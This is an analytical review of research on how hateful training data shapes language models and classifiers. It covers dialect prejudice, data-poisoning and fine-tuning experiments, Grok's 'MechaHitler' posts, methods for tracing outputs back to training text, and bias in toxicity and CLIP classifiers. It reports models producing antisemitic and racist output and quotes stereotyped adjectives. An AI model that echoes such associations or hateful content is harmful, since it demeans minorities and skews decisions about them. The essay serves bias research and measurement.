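These experiments used a much higher concentration of hateful material than a normal web crawl contains. 4chan's low rank in the Washington Post's audit means it supplied at most about 0.0002% of C4's tokens. Li and colleagues' preferred mixture was 10% 4chan data, roughly 50,000 times that share. All the pages in C4 that promote hate or violence make up only about 0.3% of it, which is still far below 10%.

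The timing of the posts in training also matters. Xing and colleagues used 1.2 million tokens of junk, less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3's original corpus. The posts had a measurable effect because they came near the end of training, with little afterwards to counteract them. The same posts scattered through the original corpus would probably have had no detectable effect. Wald and Pfahler's experiment has the same limitation, so its results apply best to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own forum or chat logs.

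Even a small amount of hateful text could still affect how a model treats a small minority if a hateful group wrote a large share of the sentences about them. None of these experiments varied that share. A direct test would train one model on a corpus without one hateful group's posts, train a control model on the same corpus without an equal number of harmless sentences about the same minorities, and compare the two models' bias toward each minority.

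Such a test would need a better way of choosing text than a toxicity score. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed one possible method for Common Crawl in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. It detects which group a text mentions, then classifies how positively or negatively the text portrays that group. In principle, this could catch a polite sentence that demeans a minority and ignore a rude one that mentions no group.

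The other uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. Most of the models tested have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the one in Trhlik and colleagues' study is smaller. Xing and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only on reasoning. No one seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on a much larger model.

Larger models use context better, which may limit the damage, but they may also learn more from a few bad examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from fine-tuning data that contained a small amount of it. This was also a fine-tuning study, so it doesn't settle what a small amount of hateful text does in pretraining.

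## Do finished models still show these associations, and can they be traced to a source?

Finished models seldom insult people outright, but in tests as recent as early 2026 they still rated people as less intelligent and less employable for writing in African American English. Researchers who run such tests mostly suspect the training data is the cause. The main studies didn't trace a model's judgements to particular documents, and outsiders can't do so for most commercial models.

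### What post-training hides

Post-training makes open insults rare, so when a finished model is asked what African Americans are like, its answer will mostly reflect that training. A test that never names the group can reveal more of what the model learned in pretraining.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* later that year) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

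The researchers put each version into a prompt that asked what a person who says this tends to be, and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. An adjective x is associated with the dialect if the average of this quantity over all the pairs is positive:

log [ P(x | African American version) ÷ P(x | standard version) ]

Both versions mean the same thing, so any difference should come from the dialect. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and also asked the models explicitly about African Americans. To study the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback. Favourability in the table runs from −2 to 2.

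| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives when the prompt names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives when only the dialect differs | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The adjectives for African Americans became much kinder when the prompt stated their race, but did not change significantly when dialect was the only clue. OpenAI probably also changed other things between the two models, so human feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

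The same prejudice affected hypothetical decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For first-degree murder, they gave a death sentence rather than life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

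Post-training doesn't always improve even the overt associations. *Aligning to What?* used the same kind of test, and all its models favoured negative adjectives when African Americans were explicitly named. Stereotypes can also persist in positive wording. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote stereotyped text about African Americans' upbringings in a more positive tone than the human texts it used for comparison, so a sentiment score would count the models' text as an improvement.

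### Retests on newer models

The most extensive retest is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. The texts came in 35 pairs, each with the same content in two dialects. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed, in percentage points, when the text was in African American English.

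| Question | Average change | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first gap is the largest, but the drop in intelligence is more worrying. A model could treat "professional" as a question about formality, but it's harder to find an innocent explanation for that drop. Törnberg wrote the pairs for the experiment, and there are only 35, so the exact sizes of the gaps could differ for real posts. Their direction is very consistent, though.

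Törnberg also tested the effect of names by changing only the first name in 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. But 18 of them rated texts with Black names as more aggressive, by an average of about one percentage point. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for the best-known test of hiring bias without correcting less visible biases. That would fit what Hofmann and colleagues found, but Törnberg didn't compare models before and after post-training.

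The measured bias also depends on whether models rate texts one at a time or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models were given both versions of a tweet together, the gaps in ratings mostly grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase. A system that ranks job applicants makes similar comparisons between people, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the problem.

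In the side-by-side test, the gaps widened when the prompts for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini labelled each tweet's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models respond more favourably when race is explicit. But the two tests weren't quite the same. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without including any of their writing, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of tweets that were already in the prompt.

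They also fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the gaps for about half the traits but increased others. The results were no more reliable when it rated them side by side. None of these retests covers the models released later in 2026.

### Hostile text isn't the only possible cause

Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice comes from pretraining. Web corpora contain parodies of African American English, and developers' filters and human raters are better at catching open racism than this kind of mockery. The researchers did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, many people outside hateful groups also write such parodies.

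Another possibility is that models respond badly to text they predict poorly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten models would describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English. They also measured each variety's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text.

| Variety | Average perplexity | Negative adjectives, compared with standard American English |
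|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | Less likely |
| Standard American English | 71 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | More likely |
| African American English | 243 | More likely |

The models were harsher on the two varieties they predicted badly. For roommates who spoke Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The effects were also small, only slightly larger than those of a meaningless change such as liking red instead of blue.

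Unfamiliarity can't easily explain everything, though. The word that rose most for neighbours who spoke Pidgin was "foreign", and for tenants it was "corrupt", which matches a common stereotype about Nigerians. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The researchers also checked whether the models were biased against any dialect or any departure from standard English, and concluded that such a general bias wasn't enough to explain the results.

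Developers' own choices may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues that found quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. If filters remove ordinary writing in the dialect but miss polite mockery of it, the mockery becomes a larger share of the training data. The same paper cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, also tend to give higher scores to standard English. Post-training could then add to the prejudice rather than just fail to remove it.

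### Hateful output and the inference about its source

Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh's group at the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied much more hostile output. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023), the researchers pressed language models to write abuse about 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups. They collected about 1.34 million responses from ten models and recorded how abusive each model's responses became and whom they targeted.

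The researchers studied Google's PaLM 2 in most detail, with its adjustable safety filters at their weakest setting. About 93% of the 75,960 runs produced toxic text at least once. The model often targeted groups that none of the starting statements was about, including women, immigrants and LGBTQ people. The researchers also trained word embeddings on the output, and "terrorists" was the nearest neighbour of "Muslims". Of 10,484 responses that mentioned the Holocaust, an automatic check flagged 94.9% as misrepresenting it.

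These results show what the models could produce when pushed, not what ordinary users saw. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the method. Google strengthened its safeguards after the researchers reported the problem.

*How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's newer test, which does not require a model to write anything hateful. The researchers took 1,000 hostile statements, blanked out the name of the targeted group, and measured how strongly the remaining words pointed the model towards each possible group. They used Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution by averaging the change it makes when added to different combinations of the other words.

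In tests of Mistral 7B and two generations each of Llama and Gemma, Jews were among the three groups with the highest bias scores in four of the five models. Gemma 2 had much higher scores for Jews and Muslims than the first Gemma, so a newer model isn't necessarily less biased. Llama 3 was the least biased overall.

A high score could partly reflect knowledge of stereotypes. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles about antisemitism would still link "control the world" with Jews, because that is a well-known conspiracy theory. But the smaller of the two sets of statements contained ten about each of ten groups, so a model that recognised every intended target equally well would give all the groups similar scores. The uneven scores therefore suggest something beyond equal recognition, which could include better recognition of antisemitic claims than of others.

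KhudaBukhsh and colleagues infer that the cause is hateful training data. The 2023 paper says the models had likely been exposed to considerable racist and antisemitic content. In *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (Guarino, 2025), KhudaBukhsh told ABC News that a model may, for example, combine texts that treat exterminating pests as normal with texts that compare a people to cockroaches.

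That is plausible, and it resembles the way embeddings place words with similar neighbours close together. But the group measured outputs and associations, and never compared models with different training data. In the 2023 paper, PaLM 2 was the only model to use the Nazi term "Untermenschen" unprompted. The researchers wondered whether it had seen more Nazi-sympathising text or was just larger, with a richer vocabulary, but left the question open.

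### What caused Grok's antisemitic posts?

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update the night before had added outdated instructions to Grok's usual ones, and that the additions remained in use for 16 hours.

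xAI experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and blamed three lines. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the result was that Grok reinforced hate speech already present in a thread. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quotes it.

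Training, instructions and live posts could each have contributed, and separate tests could isolate them.

| Possible cause | How to test it | What xAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Associations learned in training | Give the same instructions and posts to a model with different training data | No such test |
| Instructions | Keep the model and posts, and change the instructions | Three lines caused the behaviour |
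| Posts the model was reading | Keep the model and instructions, and change the thread | Grok echoed hateful posts, with no figures given |

xAI's account is good evidence that the instructions triggered the episode. It doesn't show that training played no part. An instruction to be blunt doesn't mention Jews, so the antisemitic content had to come from the threads, the training data or both. A model that had learned fewer antisemitic associations might have followed the same instructions by being rude about something else.

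xAI's first public statement, which CBS News quotes, had in fact talked about updating the model "where training could be improved". Experts interviewed by Czopek (2025), for *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that Grok's training and instructions had both probably contributed. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, but also that a single sentence in the instructions can greatly change a chatbot's replies.

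A related problem with the newer Grok 4 was easier to trace to text the model retrieved while answering users. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. xAI responded by instructing the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity. Removing hateful posts from the training corpus would not have prevented this, because the model found the meme after training.

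### Does antisemitism on Reddit end up in chatbots?

CTech's *Reddit is a major resource for AI training*, which summarises a report by The Free Press, warns that chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT are absorbing antisemitism from Reddit. It gives examples of abusive posts that Reddit reportedly said did not break its rules, including a call for Judaism to be wiped off the earth. It also mentions Reddit's licensing deal with Google and Reddit's claim to be the most cited website in AI answers.

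This is reasonable evidence that hateful posts are available to developers, but it doesn't establish that the posts survived filtering or changed a model. The article reports no test of any chatbot's output. Citations are also weak evidence about training, because a chatbot usually cites pages it looked up while answering. If an answer repeats an antisemitic post from a cited Reddit thread, the cause may be the same kind of live search that led Grok 4 to the meme.

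The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested four leading models in 2025, and Meta's Llama did worst on questions about Holocaust conspiracy theories. According to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns* (2025), the League asked whether this indicated latent antisemitism in Llama's training data but did not claim to have shown it. Meta objected that the test made models choose from fixed answers, which is not how people normally use them.

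### Tracing an output back to training text

Suppose a model writes a hostile sentence about Muslims, and someone wants to know whether it learned this from pages shared on r/WhiteRights. There are two main ways to investigate without retraining the model.

#### Searching for the same words

In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool for its Olmo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the more unusual ones, and displays the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because its index is sorted, like a dictionary.

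A match proves that the passage was in the training data. If the passage is long and appears on only one forum, the model very probably memorised it from there. A short phrase is much weaker evidence of the source, since it could appear in thousands of documents, including news reports that condemn it.

Failing to find an exact match for a model's output in the training data proves very little, because a model can express what it learned in new words. Exact search is especially unhelpful for the dialect tests, where the output may be a single adjective such as "lazy". That word appears all over the web, so finding it wouldn't explain why a model associates it with African American English.

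#### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one document and retrained the model. For a document z, the estimate is

change in f ≈ (1 ÷ N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and N is the number of training documents. L(z, θ) is the training penalty on document z, and f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of "lazy" after a certain tweet. The symbol ∇ lists how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. H is a table describing how steeply the average penalty rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

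At the end of ideal training, the documents' pushes on the parameters cancel out. If z is removed, the parameters shift until the remaining pushes cancel out again. In the formula, H⁻¹ turns the missing push into a shift in the parameters, and ∇f(θ) turns that shift into a change in the output. If the result is negative, removing the document should make "lazy" less likely.

Brunet and colleagues used estimates of this kind to find the newspaper articles behind a gender stereotype, then confirmed the result by retraining. This is much harder with a large language model, because H would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

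The formula also assumes that training has converged and that removing the documents is a small change. Developers usually stop training large language models before they converge, and removing all of a hateful group's posts might have more than a small effect on what a model associates with a rarely mentioned minority. The estimates can identify documents worth investigating, but confirming their effect requires retraining the model without them.

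#### Why most commercial models are out of reach

Both methods require the training corpus, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Fourteen of the 19 models that Törnberg tested are proprietary. Anyone can download the other five, but their developers haven't released the full pretraining data. Outsiders could search Common Crawl instead, but a match there would show only that a developer could have used the text.

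Developers could run these tests on their own models. Outsiders could start with T5, an older Google model that Hofmann and colleagues studied. Google trained it on the C4 dataset, so outsiders could search the public copy of C4 for parodies of African American English, retrain a small version of T5 without them, and see whether its prejudice against the dialect weakens.

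## What do classification models learn from hateful content?

A classifier trained on hateful content can learn to recognise abuse. It can also learn to treat the name of an abused group as a sign of abuse, especially if the training examples include few harmless posts about that group. Both effects can occur in the same model, and measuring only overall accuracy will not reveal the second.

### How a group's name becomes evidence of toxicity

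A classifier estimates how likely a post is to be toxic from the words in it. By Bayes' rule, a single word should change that estimate as follows:

odds of toxic, given the word = odds of toxic × P(word | toxic) ÷ P(word | harmless)

The odds are the probability that the post is toxic divided by the probability that it is harmless. Suppose "gay" occurs in 3% of the toxic posts in the training data and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The word multiplies the odds by six. A neutral sentence that would be 10% likely to be toxic without the word has odds of 1 to 9. Adding "gay" raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

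A classifier that uses context should do better than this, because the words around "gay" in "I am a gay man" differ from those in an insult. But it can only learn the difference from harmless examples that contain "gay", and the training data may have very few of them.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, gave the first systematic account of this error. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, and had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". When they counted identity terms in the training data, they found that some were much more common in toxic comments:

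| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The third column covers all comments, including toxic ones, so the share of harmless comments containing "gay" must have been lower than 0.5%. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, only about 0.23% of harmless comments contained "gay", the word multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by roughly 13, and more than half of the comments containing it were toxic.

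These comments came from Wikipedia editors, but a hateful group's posts could easily cause the same error. Imagine 100,000 labelled posts, of which 10% are toxic. The name of a certain people appears in 50 toxic posts and 450 harmless ones, so it doesn't help predict whether a post is toxic. A developer then adds 1,000 posts from a hateful forum, all labelled toxic, and 250 of them name that people. Now 300 of the 750 posts that name them are toxic, or 40%, although the overall share of toxic posts has risen only from 10% to 11%. A classifier trained on these posts could learn to rate harmless posts about these people as more toxic, even though every label is correct.

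#### Adding harmless examples

In that example, about 2,000 more harmless posts naming the people would remove the imbalance. Dixon and colleagues similarly added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the terms with the most uneven counts. They assumed that published articles were harmless, so they didn't need people to label the passages, and a check of 1,000 texts found that 99.5% were harmless. They also balanced the examples by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and a classifier could otherwise have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long texts.

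They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity terms into toxic and harmless templates. For each term t, they compared the share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged (the false positive rate, FPR) with the rate for all terms together, then added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The extra passages reduced this sum by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages increased it slightly, to 77.7, so the benefit came from the choice of passages, not the amount of text. Overall, the classifier still separated toxic from harmless comments almost exactly as well as before.

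This remedy takes little effort, but more than two-thirds of the measured gap remained, and developers have to know which terms to balance. The template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced a large test set of online comments and measures that don't depend on where a site sets its cut-off score.

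In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) reported that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". One of their remedies, which they call blindness, hides identity terms from the classifier. The two sentences should then score the same, but the classifier could miss more attacks that depend on who the target is.

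The harm the error does depends on how a site uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a cut-off, people will find it harder to discuss being gay there. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" could appear sooner than others.

### When the labels themselves are biased

Adding harmless examples won't help much if the people who label them mistake them for toxic ones. This is the main concern with African American English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several large hate-speech datasets. According to the summary in Ghimire (2025), *How AI Fails*, they found a strong correlation between features of the dialect and "toxic" labels in all of them, and models trained on the data learned to associate the dialect with abuse even in harmless text. More tweets labelled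 in the same way would reinforce that association, so correcting it requires better labels.

Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first set and 0.15 for the second. The average "identity hate" score was low for both sets, but nearly nine times as high for the African American English tweets (0.046).

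These figures probably overstate the bias. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but some may well have been abusive, and the two sets had different content. The median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for much of the gap. Törnberg's 2026 test is more convincing on this point, because nearly all the models rated texts as toxic more often in African American English even though the content was the same.

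Neither test shows that labels were the cause. Ghimire blames the scarcity of the dialect in training data, which could make a classifier flag language because it is unfamiliar. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model on the same tweets with different labels.

The same classifier's scores also change with identity terms. Ghimire tested a sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman, and it scored 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. A site that removes everything scoring above 0.70 would delete only the "Muslim" version, even though its rule doesn't mention religion.

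#### Whose judgement does a classifier reproduce?

People often disagree about whether a post is hateful, so a classifier's behaviour also depends on who labelled its examples. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with the individual labels in two hate-speech datasets that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. The models matched the labels of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women about equally well. Each group's score was usually within 0.02 of the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

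Urbinati and colleagues also compared how well each model's confidence fitted an individual's labels and the majority's labels. In the dataset with 44,671 messages, the gap between the two was larger for non-white annotators than for white ones in 10 of the 11 models. They take this as a sign of bias that ordinary accuracy scores miss. But in the other dataset, which has fewer messages and many more labels per message, non-white men had the smallest gap in 10 of the 11 models. The result seems to depend too much on the dataset to support a general conclusion about whose judgement these models follow.

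### Labelling a whole community as hateful

Labelling posts by hand is slow, so one shortcut is to label every post from a hateful community as hateful and every other post as harmless. A classifier trained this way learns to estimate the probability that a post comes from the community. This is not the same as the probability that the post is hateful, because members also differ from other people in their slang, favourite subjects and running jokes.

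For *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) gathered nearly 1.5 million posts from communities that Reddit had banned for hosting or promoting offensive, abusive or hateful content. Only 260,815 of the posts, or about 17%, contained a word from a list of offensive terms. The remaining 83% must include both politely worded hostility and ordinary conversation, though the word list can't show how much of each. Labeling every post from these communities as hateful would catch the polite hostility, but it would also mislabel the ordinary conversation.

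These wrong labels do the most damage when harmless posts contain words that are typical of the hateful community. "Good morning, everyone" is probably about as common elsewhere, so the classifier learns little from it. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards r/fatpeoplehate, a forum that mocked fat people. Its members presumably wrote about food and weight a lot, so a classifier trained with the shortcut might flag a request for diet advice.

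The shortcut also makes the identity-term error worse. On an anti-Muslim forum, even a neutral mention of a mosque would count as an example of hatred. A developer could reduce this error by taking the harmless examples from communities that discuss the same people without hostility, such as a Muslim forum, so that the subject no longer distinguishes the two sets. Testing on hateful posts from a community that was absent from training would help show whether the classifier had learned to recognise hatred or just one forum's slang.

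The Stormfront dataset avoids the problem because people labelled its sentences individually. The same forum can then supply both hateful and harmless examples, and the classifier has to distinguish them.

### HateBERT and the case for exposure

Caselli and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on unlabelled posts from the banned communities and called the result HateBERT. They then fine-tuned both BERT and HateBERT on three datasets of tweets that people had labelled individually.

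The extra pretraining made the model's predictions more hostile. For the blank after "Women are", BERT's three most likely words were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". HateBERT's were all insults about women's intelligence.

HateBERT was nonetheless better at detecting abuse. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over five runs. Macro F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are right with the share of relevant posts it finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

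| Dataset | What the classifier should find | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Any offensive language, including swearing | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against women and migrants | 0.480 | 0.516 |

The improvement on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs, but the other two improvements are clear. The gains are larger for insults and hate speech than for offensive language in general, probably because even a model that has read little abuse can recognise common swear words.

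A hostile association can help a model detect abuse because fine-tuning changes how the model uses it. A model that has learned which insults people direct at women can use that knowledge to label a post as abusive. This fits the finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes models worse at identifying toxicity.

HateBERT's advantage didn't always carry over to other datasets. After fine-tuning on OffensEval or AbusEval, the two broader datasets, it did at least slightly better than BERT on the others. After fine-tuning on HatEval, which covers only hatred of women and migrants, it did worse than BERT, scoring 0.543 against 0.572 on OffensEval and 0.555 against 0.590 on AbusEval.

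The hostility of the posts may not have caused the gains. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, so any large collection of Reddit posts might have made it better at understanding informal writing. Caselli and colleagues describe HateBERT as having shifted towards both social media language and abuse. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to train another copy of BERT on the same amount of ordinary Reddit text.

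They also didn't report how often HateBERT wrongly flagged harmless posts about particular groups. They say the fine-tuned models do not flag too many posts overall, but call HateBERT "intrinsically biased" and advise against using it without human supervision. A detector's average score might improve because it finds more abuse of women, even if it also flags more harmless posts about women.

### Which groups do partisan models protect?

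Feng and colleagues did report results for each group, though they studied partisan text rather than hateful communities. They started with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and continued its pretraining on four collections of roughly equal size: left-leaning Reddit forums, right-leaning Reddit forums, left-leaning news and right-leaning news. Before this training, they used a hate-speech classifier to remove potentially hateful content. They then fine-tuned every version on the same labelled posts, so differences between the detectors should come from the partisan text.

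The text did change the models' apparent politics. Feng and colleagues scored them on a questionnaire with a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, by far the most noticeable change. On average, Reddit posts shifted its social score by 1.60 and news shifted it by 0.64, so user-generated content influenced its answers to social questions more than journalism did.

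The next table shows how well each version detected hate speech against ten groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
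| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+ and Latino people and women than either right-leaning version. The gap between the best and worst versions was about two points for Black people and Latino people, and 1.4 points for women. Both right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against white people, by up to 1.7 points. In one example, only the left-leaning versions caught a post that complained about "race mixing with asians". In another, only the right-leaning versions classified a joke accusing priests of child abuse as hateful.

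Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hatred of dominant groups such as men and white people. The evidence for men is mixed. The model trained on right-leaning news had the highest score and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest. The gap of 3.2 points was the largest in the table. The right-leaning Reddit model also had the lowest or joint lowest score for eight of the ten groups, so some of its disadvantage may come from a general loss of detection ability rather than partisan bias about particular groups.

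The differences are small. Overall scores on the same hate-speech dataset ranged from 88.3 to 88.8, and repeated runs varied by a few tenths of a point. Scores for individual groups probably vary more, because each rests on fewer posts, so a half-point gap between two versions means little. The consistent pattern across several minorities is better evidence than any single number. Even a two-point gap could affect many people on a platform that classifies millions of posts a day.

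The overall effect was larger for misinformation. The detector based on the original RoBERTa scored 88.8, compared with 88.6 after further training on left-leaning news and 86.0 after further training on right-leaning Reddit posts. Left-leaning versions were more likely to flag false claims from right-leaning media and to miss those from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. Right-leaning versions did the opposite.

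Combining the partisan versions in an ensemble, where several models contribute to each decision, worked better than choosing the best one. The ensemble scored 90.2 on hate speech, 1.4 points above the best single version, and 90.9 on misinformation. It costs more to run, and the researchers say people may have to settle cases where the models disagree.

Feng and colleagues removed potentially hateful content, so their results suggest that a classifier can become unfair even without it. They don't show how much more unfair the classifier would become if that content were left in. Someone could measure this by repeating the experiment with HateBERT's training posts, a matching set of ordinary Reddit posts, and the same breakdown by target.

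### Faces classified as criminal

Image classifiers can also learn hostile associations, and researchers have tested whether larger datasets make these associations worse. They tested CLIP models, which learn from captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, the user supplies several possible descriptions, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

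*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B. The share of Black women's faces classified as "criminal" rose from 21.2% with the smaller dataset to 41.3% with the larger one. The researchers compared only one size of model, so the effect of a larger dataset may differ at other model sizes.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models, using photographs of 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. The models had to choose among eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The table shows the share of men the models classified as "criminal".

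| Model and dataset | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller), LAION-400M | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller), LAION-2B | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller), LAION-400M | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller), LAION-2B | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger), LAION-400M | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger), LAION-2B | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

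When trained on the larger dataset, the large model, ViT-L-14, classified far more men of every race as criminals, while the two smaller models classified fewer. More data therefore doesn't have one predictable effect, and the result for large models comes from only one design.

The gap between groups can also grow while the overall rate falls. ViT-B-32 classified fewer men of every race as criminals after training on LAION-2B, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. The gap also grew in ViT-L-14, from 4 to 16 points, but narrowed slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23 points.

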